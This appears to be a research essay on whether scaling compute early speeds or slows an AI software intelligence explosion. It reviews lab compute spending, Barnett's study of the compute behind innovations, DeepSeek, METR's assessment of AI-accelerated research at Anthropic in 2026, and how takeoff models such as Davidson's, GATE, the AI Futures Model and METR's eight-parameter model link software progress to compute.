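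Researchers had more compute for experiments each year, so none of these figures shows how fast methods would have improved if the world's supply of chips had stopped growing.

Scale dependence could also mean that estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are too high, because larger training runs may have produced some of the gains that economists attribute to research. For this reason, Epoch AI's Anson Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, even though his higher estimate of the overall rate of software progress would by itself raise r. But AI researchers might find new methods that scale unusually well, or many that work at any scale.

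### Whether more compute adds to the software overhang

The software overhang grows only if methods that developers have not yet found or adopted become more valuable with more compute. Transformers also become more valuable with scale, but developers who already use them get that benefit automatically whenever they train a larger model, so none of it is left to exploit at takeoff.

A method whose benefit grows with compute can produce a larger jump when it is discovered late. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, replacing LSTMs with Transformers in 2017 produced a gain of about 77 times. If everyone had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and then adopted the modern recipe, including the Chinchilla correction, the gain would have been about 1,700 times, all at once.

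The size of this effect depends on how steeply the gain rises with compute and how much additional compute early scaling provides. In the earlier worked example, takeoff started with three times as much training compute if 70% of software growth responded to faster hardware growth, and with 84 times as much if software did not respond. The table shows how much more valuable an undiscovered method would be in each case if its gain rose at one of the rates estimated for past improvements.

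| Past improvement whose scaling the new method resembles | Increase in gain for ten times the compute | For three times the compute | For 84 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 5.6 times |
| Mixture of experts, on Krajewski and colleagues' estimates | 1.15 times | 1.07 times | 1.3 times |
| Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |

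The effect is small for most kinds of improvement, and becomes large only if developers have missed something comparable to the Transformer. That is possible, but larger improvements are also harder to miss. Forethought argues that if the Transformer were still unknown in 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, but researchers would probably still notice it soon. Researchers with more compute need less skill to recognize such a method, because its advantage outweighs the effects of imperfect tuning.

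The Chinchilla correction is a real example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, researchers probably took until 2022 to find the mistake because it made little difference in smaller runs and finding it required an expensive series of large ones. They found it fairly soon after it began to matter. If this one case is typical, early scaling makes undiscovered methods more valuable but also leads researchers to many of them before takeoff.

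Forethought also suggests that larger computers make new groups of improvements available. This is the strongest version of the objection's third claim, and it is still a conjecture. The experiments show that some known methods become more valuable as compute grows, but they can't establish how many unknown methods will become useful at scales nobody has reached.

Reinforcement learning may be the best recent example of such a group. Developers now train reasoning models by rewarding them for answers that a program can check. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from, so the technique probably does little for very weak models. Forethought thinks that its benefits depend strongly on scale, but no published study gives its compute-equivalent gain across scales. Epoch AI says that researchers could have had the idea while models were small but needed larger ones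 to find out whether it worked.

If larger computers make new kinds of improvement available, the slow progress measured at small scale is weaker evidence about the future. Forethought gives the example of a software intelligence explosion that begins after training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP and finds many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. The evidence can therefore support either a lower or a higher estimate of the chance of an explosion, depending on whether future scales resemble past ones. Forethought leans towards thinking there is more room for improvement at larger scales, partly because a human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain and can do things that no other primate can. That comparison is a reason to expect new possibilities, but it can't be used to estimate how many would come with a given increase in compute.

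## What laboratories do with compute and what their researchers say

Early scaling speeds up research directly only if companies give experiments a good share of their new chips. Their spending shows whether they do.

### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent almost $7 billion on compute in 2024. It drew on reports in The Information and The New York Times of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took "several" to mean two, which brings research compute to $2 billion for that year. On these figures, serving users took about 26% of the total and final training runs for released models about 7%. The other two-thirds went to the rest of research and development.

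The reports relied on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI has also not explained how it distinguishes training from research.

Much smaller companies divide their compute in a similar way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million of research and development compute and about 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without that model it falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of actual computation, because chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs.

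Anthropic has since published figures for one week of July 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research and development compute that week, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% may include experiments that AI systems started as well as the compute used to run those systems, so it doesn't clearly separate AI labor from experiment compute.

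Serving customers probably takes a larger share of compute at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's revenue that year was about half its compute spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice the $8.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

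A company can move the chips that serve its customers to research when takeoff begins, so those chips act as a reserve. OpenAI could have raised its research and development compute by about a third in 2024 by cutting off all its users. A company that used half its chips for customers could double its research compute the same way. Early scaling can therefore leave some hardware overhang even when every chip is in use.

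### The compute behind published innovations

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how much compute successful ideas need, which spending figures don't show. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The list covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and includes methods for spreading a training run across many chips.

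The amount of compute varies enormously. The models in the original Transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a short test on thousands of chips.

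Among innovations that took substantial computation, the amount of computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 and a limit of eight H100 chips would each have ruled out only about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

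That average covers a decade in which experiments grew a lot. The table applies a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP (close to GPT-2's training compute) to Barnett's figures for each period.

| Date of innovation | Innovations listed | Number above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 10 | 2 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 18 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 8 |

The cap would have ruled out every innovation from 2024, so the result for half of all innovations is a poor guide to what a cap would do now. Researchers might still have found the 2024 innovations with less compute. Companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use fewer, and Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of improvement. Barnett expected that by 2028 the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and that caps at that level might slow progress.

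The growth rate is also evidence about whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the compute behind Barnett's innovations, so the published experiments have been shrinking by about half each year relative to the largest training runs. If useful experiments had to use a fixed fraction of frontier compute, they should have grown as fast as the largest runs. However, companies may run near-frontier tests later and in private, and Barnett's figures leave out much of that follow-up work.

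The study also leaves out ideas that failed. If nine ideas in ten fail, testing the one that worked took only a small part of the compute used in the research. A company with ten times the chips can try many more ideas, even if each test would fit on eight chips. Barnett's figures are therefore better evidence about whether early scaling makes new improvements possible than about how much it speeds up the search for them. They suggest that researchers could have made many of the improvements without large computers, at least until about 2023.

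### DeepSeek and progress with scarce chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of rapid software progress by a company with limited hardware. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta had used 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which V3 generally matched or beat.

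On its face, this suggests that scarce compute does little to hinder software progress and may even encourage it. Barnett argued similarly from the list of innovations that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already had enough hardware.

But DeepSeek was not very short of chips when it developed V3. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market after the first restrictions and could sell it legally for about a year. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly also bought about 10,000 older A100 chips before any restrictions applied. V3 is therefore evidence of what a company could do with a moderate stock of good chips, but it is little evidence of what would happen if that stock stopped growing for years.

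DeepSeek also used a good deal of that stock for research. By Barnett's estimates, the successful, published experiments behind the five innovations in V3 that DeepSeek developed itself took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If its chips ran at a third of their peak speed during the final training run, that run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so those experiments alone used about a sixth as much compute as the run.

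Other organizations paid for most of the remaining research. Barnett counted 17 innovations in V3, 12 of which came from elsewhere. A company behind the frontier can read papers, hear rumors, examine rivals' models or simply learn that something is possible. It can also distill a rival's model. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or the Chinese company Moonshot did. That disclosure doesn't show how much V3 gained from distillation, but any gain would partly reflect a rival's compute.

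Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, and so should spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, which is too little evidence to show whether they are right.

DeepSeek quickly worked through much of its own software overhang with modest hardware, mostly by applying improvements others had already found. It would have had fewer to borrow if American companies had also lacked chips. The case is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leading companies would find new methods with less compute.

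### Anthropic's surge in code

Export controls limited one company's chips while its rivals kept getting more. At Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, AI greatly increased the labor available for research while compute kept growing. If experiments are a hard limit on progress, that extra labor should have achieved very little.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

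Anthropic also tried to measure how much of its research Claude was doing, using an automation index introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the level of automation. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but it did none of the work entirely on its own. Since Claude did the rating, the trend is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

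Claude has apparently improved at choosing experiments too. In an internal test that Anthropic described in June, researchers compared Claude's choice of next step with a human's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Better choices could save compute by reducing wasted experiments.

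#### From code to research speed

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated what the growth in code might mean for research. Kwa (2026) used an earlier figure from Anthropic, which was that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't help with the other half, their output would rise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa then applied a formula that Greenblatt had suggested:

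research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's estimate of researchers' output barely depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If coding and other work were strong complements, code output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If they were close substitutes, a much smaller speedup would have been enough, because researchers would have moved most of their time into coding. These two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about eightfold.

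However, lines of code are a poor measure of work. In a randomized METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Researchers also now write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, perhaps partly for fun. Kwa estimated about 2.5 times the output per researcher, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the approach.

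METR later estimated the speed of progress more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

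The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

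Even so, the assessment marks a considerable change within a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of that pace caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's assessment that the company had already passed it.

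#### What the gap suggests about compute

A 45-fold rise in code and a doubling in the pace of progress look like evidence of a severe bottleneck. Most of the gap, though, probably has nothing to do with compute. On Kwa's simplest assumptions, 45 times as much code makes researchers only 6.7 times as productive, because coding is half the job. Greenblatt's formula then reduces this to a 2.8-fold increase in research speed. If coding and other work are fairly strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers' output rises only 3.7-fold and research speed about doubles. (Kwa's convenient cancellation doesn't hold for an increase this large.)

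METR's figure also understates the change in software progress, because capability depends on hardware as well. Suppose hardware had been adding 0.7 OOM of effective compute a year and software 1 OOM, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. If the total of 1.7 OOM doubled while hardware growth stayed the same, software progress must have sped up 2.7-fold. Counting only the 80% of the increase that METR attributes to AI gives 2.4-fold. If the total instead rose 1.4-fold, as METR estimates, software progress would have sped up about 1.7-fold from all causes.

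The next table compares these figures with the CES formula's predictions for different values of σ. The predictions use equal weights, fixed compute and Kwa's two possible increases in labor.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 2.8 times the labor | Research speed with 6.7 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| σ = 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| σ = 1 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
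| σ = 2.58 | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |

Only the first row's prediction is clearly too low. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments was close to zero, so the acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against that version of the compute bottleneck. It can't distinguish a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 or more, because the increase in labor is still too small for their predictions to differ much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That conclusion fits the view that labor can replace compute, but it also fits a σ of 0.7, at which researchers could double their speed before they came close to the ceiling of 5.

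The evidence against a very low σ also has a weakness, because the formula assumes that labor and compute were in balance before the AI labor arrived. If σ is low and companies had already built up a compute overhang within research, Anthropic may be using it up in 2026, and extra labor would soon stop helping. Todd mentions that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if compute were becoming the scarcer input, but growing customer demand could also raise them.

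The comparison is also difficult because METR measured progress since October 2025, whereas the 45-fold figure covers only July to September 2026. Code output was only 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, so for most of the period the increase in labor was probably closer to the table's first column. Even allowing for slightly different baselines, the jump from 8-fold to over 45-fold between consecutive quarters also suggests that a line of code no longer represents the same amount of work. New models take months to train, so some of the effect of the latest coding labor may not have appeared yet.

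### What researchers expect from more or less compute

Since neither the spending data nor the Anthropic figures measure how much compute speeds up research, forecasters have asked researchers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, polled them about having ten times as much experiment compute. Their answers imply that this would yield about 2.5 times as much research effort, a figure the group has used as a parameter in modeling takeoff. An earlier survey for *AI 2027* implies that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.43.

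Greenblatt guessed that cutting a company's compute to a fifth, while keeping the same human researchers, would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, he expected the same cut to make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the company could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

These figures are easier to compare as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in research speed for a 1% change in compute. The elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which speed changes divided by the logarithm of the factor by which compute changes. For the poll, it is log 2.5 / log 10, or 0.40.

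| Judgement | Original figure | Elasticity | Implied effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project poll | 10 times the compute gives 2.5 times the effort | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| *AI 2027* survey | exponent of 0.43 | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt, human researchers | a fifth of the compute halves the speed | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt's formula, as used by Kwa | exponent of 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
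| Greenblatt, automated research | a fifth of the compute makes research 3.5 times slower | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

The first four figures are very close to one another, but they are not all independent, because Greenblatt supplied two of them and checked his guess against the *AI 2027* survey. All four are also well above 0.24, the figure implied by the guess, mentioned earlier, that doubling Anthropic's chips would multiply its research output by 1.18.

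The last row is a broader measure, in which Greenblatt attributes about 0.5 of the elasticity to experiments and another 0.25 to running more AI researchers. He assumed that compute changes the number of these researchers but not their speed or quality. He halved the effect of their number to allow for duplicated work, then rounded the result up slightly because he expected experiments to matter more once labor was abundant. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a similar scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and only compute limits the pace of progress.

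If these judgements are right, the elasticity for compute is nearly twice as high after automation as before. The objection to early scaling is strongest under this pattern. Even so, compute would account for much of software progress before takeoff. The *AI 2027* survey implies an elasticity of about 0.3 for adding researchers. Given OpenAI's past growth in compute and staff, this means compute supplied about 70% of the growth in research effort. In the earlier example, a 70% response left an extra software overhang of about 0.5 OOM, with three times as much hardware in use at takeoff.

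With an elasticity of 0.78, tripling the hardware would make research after takeoff about 2.4 times as fast. That figure is probably too high here, because a company that reaches takeoff with less efficient software needs more hardware to run each AI researcher, so it may have no more of them than it would have had otherwise. If the extra hardware helps only by allowing more experiments, research is about 1.7 times as fast, or less if the inefficient software also makes each experiment need more compute.

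#### How much weight the judgements can bear

Researchers at leading companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how many good ideas remain untested for lack of chips and how often small experiments give misleading results. They have usually also seen their own compute grow severalfold. Their answers are therefore somewhat useful as estimates of what a moderate change in compute would do now.

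People are not very good at judging their own productivity, though. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey was too small and too vague to provide much evidence.

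The wording of the questions can also change the answers. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that asking people how much AI speeds up their present work ignores how AI changes the work they choose to do. Compute affects that choice too. A researcher with ten times the chips would change which experiments they run as well as how many, and one with a fifth of the chips might, after a few months, find ways to test the same ideas with less compute. Answers about a sudden change in compute may therefore overstate the long-run harm of having less and understate the long-run benefit of having more.

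The greatest limitation is that we can't determine σ from an elasticity with respect to compute. With a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, ten times the compute gives 2.4 times the research effort, which is almost exactly the poll's answer. With a σ of 1 and a weight of 0.4 on compute, it gives 2.5 times. We can't use Greenblatt's guess about a cut to choose between these cases, because he assumed a σ of 1 to make it. But with a thousand times the labor, ten times the compute would multiply research effort by 8.3 in the first case and still by only 2.5 in the second.

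A better poll would ask researchers how much ten times the compute would help their present team, and how much it would help if the team already had ten times as many equally good people. If σ is 0.7, the first answer should be a factor of 2.4 and the second a factor of about 4. The two answers should be the same if σ is 1.

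## How takeoff models tie software progress to compute

Forecasters who simulate takeoff must assume a value for σ, because they need an equation for software progress. The form of that equation determines much of what a simulation can show about early scaling. The best-known models differ on all three of the most important choices: whether compute is an input to software research, how well labor can replace it, and whether better software leads to more chips or more money to buy them.

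### Davidson's compute-centric model

Most later models borrow from the one Davidson published in 2023 while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Epoch AI coded the model and ran its simulations, including 10,000 runs with varying parameter values, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, outlines how Davidson's model works.

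1. Davidson divides software and hardware research into many tasks. AI can do more of them as the effective compute behind the best model grows.
2. The share of tasks that AI can do, the compute available to run AI workers and the compute available for experiments together determine research effort.
3. A version of the Jones law turns research effort into better software.
4. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next.

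Software research therefore uses compute for experiments, for AI labor and for the training that makes AI labor useful. Labor and experiments are separate inputs, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Better software also leads to more hardware, because AI systems help design chips and add to economic output, which pays for more chips.

The model's early results depended on an estimate of software progress that turned out to be far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs used by Davidson and by Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Davidson built on, with what has happened since. Both were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. At 30% a year, hardware supplies most of the progress before takeoff, and early scaling has little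 software progress to displace. A simulation with the original settings would therefore tend to understate the software overhang that early scaling adds.

### GATE

Epoch AI later built its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), which covers the whole economy. In it, AI can do a tenth of all tasks at the start, and that share rises steadily over roughly the last six orders of magnitude of effective compute before full automation, which by default takes about 10^36.5 FLOP.

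Software follows the Jones law, with money as the only kind of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × (research spending)^0.14 / A^0.32

A is the level of software, as before, and θ sets the scale. Developers in GATE use compute to train and run models, but not for experiments. Even the starting figure for research spending, $5 billion a year, is an estimate of researchers' pay. Because the equation doesn't separate labor from compute, it can't represent one replacing the other.

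The small exponent on spending is the product of two estimates. Research on the chess program Stockfish suggested an exponent of about 0.4 for additional human labor. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35 because a given percentage increase in spending buys a smaller percentage increase in research labor. Ten times the spending therefore makes software improve only 38% faster. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's poll implied that ten times the experiment compute alone would multiply research effort by 2.5.

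GATE strongly links software progress back to hardware and spending. Better software lets AI do more of the economy's work, which raises output, and some of the additional output pays for chips, chip design and software research. More compute therefore eventually speeds up software research, but only by making the economy richer. An idealized planner chooses all this spending to maximize the long-run value of consumption. Whether scaling happens early is therefore a result of the model rather than a setting, so studying early scaling requires making the planner scale sooner than it otherwise would.

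The model also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its early 2025 level. Growth slows as software uses up those 4 OOM, much as in Riché's draining pools. Full automation is nearly 11 OOM beyond the largest training run of early 2025. Software can supply up to 4 of these and letting models work longer on each task up to 2.5, so hardware has to supply at least 4. With these settings, software can't drive takeoff alone, and early scaling can't leave a very large software overhang. But the ceiling is one of the least certain numbers in the model, ranging from 50 times to 100 million times the early 2025 level. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general dynamics of automation and considers its quantitative predictions much less reliable.

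### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, describes research inside a leading AI company in much more detail. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. People and AI systems share the coding, and the model combines their work into a single quantity of coding labor, L. With K for experiment compute, the main equations are:

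coding input = L^0.5

compute input = K^0.65

experiment throughput = [γ × (compute input)^ρ + (1 − γ) × (coding input)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of A = research effort / A^β

effective compute = training compute × A

The exponent of 0.5 adjusts for duplicated work, as it does in Riché's model. Extra experiment compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The third equation is the CES function. Its ρ is about −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, so coding labor and compute are slight complements.

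#### Why coding labor alone runs out

Because σ is below 1, coding labor runs into the kind of ceiling that Whitfill and Wu described. If L, K and research taste all equal 1 at today's levels, the ceiling is γ^(1/ρ), or about 15 with γ at about 0.66.

The figure of 15 is an input to the model, based on the modelers' judgement. They estimated what would happen in extreme cases, such as unlimited coding labor, and chose parameters to match. Their 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2 to about 200.

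Research effort also approaches the ceiling very slowly. With compute and taste fixed, a hundred times the coding labor doubles research effort, a thousand times multiplies it by 2.7, and a million times multiplies it by 5.2. Additional compute is much more effective. Ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by 2.6 at today's level of coding labor, by 3.0 with a thousand times the labor, and by 4.5 as coding labor grows without bound. Compute therefore matters more in the model once AI labor is abundant, which is the pattern the objection to early scaling depends on, but the effect is mild. It was much stronger in the earlier comparison with a σ of 0.7, where the multiplier rose from 2.4 to 8.3.

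#### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It multiplies throughput outside the CES function, so the ceiling of 15 does not apply to it. A company with twice the taste gets twice the value from the same experiments. In this model, better taste therefore substitutes for compute far more easily than additional coding does.

The modelers estimated taste from differences between people. They originally assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. AI taste gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so taste grows as a power of effective compute. If that power is m and the chips are fixed, taste is proportional to A^m, and software grows at a rate proportional to A^(m−β). If m is larger than β, improving taste alone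 is enough to accelerate progress. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, chose parameters that gave this a 38% chance.

An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have roughly 45 times the median's taste, but nobody has observed a researcher close to that level, so it is doubtful that the human pattern extends that far. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

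These equations contain the objection's first two claims. Suppose two companies reach the same effective compute, one with more chips and the other with better software. Their AI systems have equal taste, but the company with more chips improves its software faster because its lower A makes the next improvements easier to find and its extra chips let it run more experiments.

One part of this advantage is probably too large in the model. The model assumes that the amount of coding AI does per chip depends on total effective compute, regardless of how much comes from software. In practice, less efficient software probably makes each AI coder need more chips. The error is probably small, because additional coding labor has so little effect.

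In the model, software progress has no effect on hardware or spending, because the user sets the path of total compute in advance. The modelers know that this leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and some of them adjust their forecasts by hand to account for it. Lifland's original parameters gave a 43% chance of less than three years between full automation of coding and superintelligence. He raised this to 60%, mainly to account for these missing effects.

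### What the 2026 updates changed

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, but it has not changed how they combine compute and labor. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly changed the evidence used to predict when AI will automate coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of predicting that date, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland also raised by about a tenth the estimated rate at which AI taste improves, and raised the estimated advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4.

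The August update changed the model to simulate the training of the company's leading AI system, so a better algorithm now helps only after the company has used it in training. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this makes takeoff somewhat slower.

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply without changing the equations or parameter ranges. They kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's evidence from Anthropic, which they interpreted as a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, so the new forecast relies on a small and unusual subset of the earlier simulated runs. They considered several parameter and structural changes that might explain the miss, but reached no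 firm conclusion.

The equations may explain why the acceleration was so surprising. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rates for hardware and software, software progress must become about 2.2 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.7 times as fast, if hardware growth stays the same. With the central values above, that would require a nearly 200-fold increase in coding labor if taste didn't improve. This is probably why the runs that passed the filter tend to have fairly good AI taste already, typically equal to a median researcher's by September 2026.

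Experiment compute at about seven times its usual trend would also be enough to explain the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that experiment compute is a likely driver of it. METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training and experiments are separate uses of chips. Seven times the trend seems implausibly large, but a smaller excess could explain part of the acceleration. If it did, the filter would attribute to AI some progress that came from additional chips, and it would favor runs in which AI labor and taste are too powerful.

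### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR suspected that a forecast could manage with far fewer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the result, an eight-parameter model that Kwa built in about 15 hours in early 2026. It has two main equations:

research effort = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

growth rate of A = research effort / A^β

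Here L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labor. When AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × A, grows, but never reaches 100%.

Labor and compute combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula, so σ is 1 and holding either input fixed does not cap progress. Lifland had avoided this formula because it implies that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of people. Kwa found that implication less implausible, and expected the ratio of labor to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, too little for the choice of formula to matter much.

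The results depend on the exponents, α for labor and ζ for compute. METR assumes that they add up to between 0.8 and 1, with labor accounting for 12% to 35% of the total, which puts ζ between about 0.5 and 0.9. Ten times the compute would then multiply research effort by between 3.3 and 7.6, well above the 2.5 to 2.8 that researchers' judgements implied for human-led research. A hundred times the labor would multiply it by only 1.6 to 5.0, so labor can replace compute in this model, but only in large amounts.

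With these ranges, software progress can't keep accelerating unless the supply of people or chips grows. Close to full automation, each 1% improvement in software adds at most about 0.67% to labor, and that labor adds at most 0.23% to research effort. The same improvement makes further progress at least 0.3% harder. Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions and left out research taste, the main source of acceleration in the AI Futures Model. He therefore regards the model as a way to forecast when AI will automate research, not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

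In Kwa's model, human labor and compute follow preset paths. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and software progress does not affect chips or spending. In Kwa's tests, changing labor's share of the exponents had only a modest effect on the date of 99% automation, because labor and compute were both growing quickly. This might not hold if only compute grew faster, since labor's share determines how much the extra compute helps.

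### New algorithms that improve old training runs

Davidson's model, METR's model and the original AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying current software efficiency by training compute. This implies, conveniently but unrealistically, that effective compute rises as soon as researchers find a better algorithm, as if the company had already retrained its best model.

Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into its best model and can add 100 units a year. Its researchers then make training ten times as efficient. In these takeoff models, effective compute jumps from 100 to 1,000 units at once. If the new method instead improves only new training, the company has about 183 units after a month and needs almost 11 months to reach 1,000.

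*GATE* avoids the problem by adding up training compute weighted by the software efficiency at the time developers used it. Better software makes every existing chip more useful from then on, but it does not improve past training. The AI Futures Model has also avoided the problem since August 2026.

While training compute and software both grow steadily, the free upgrade makes effective compute too high by a constant factor. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software tenfold, that factor is about 2.4. Modelers largely cancel out this error when they fit a model to current capabilities. During takeoff, however, software may improve much faster than the company can retrain its systems, which would make the error grow.

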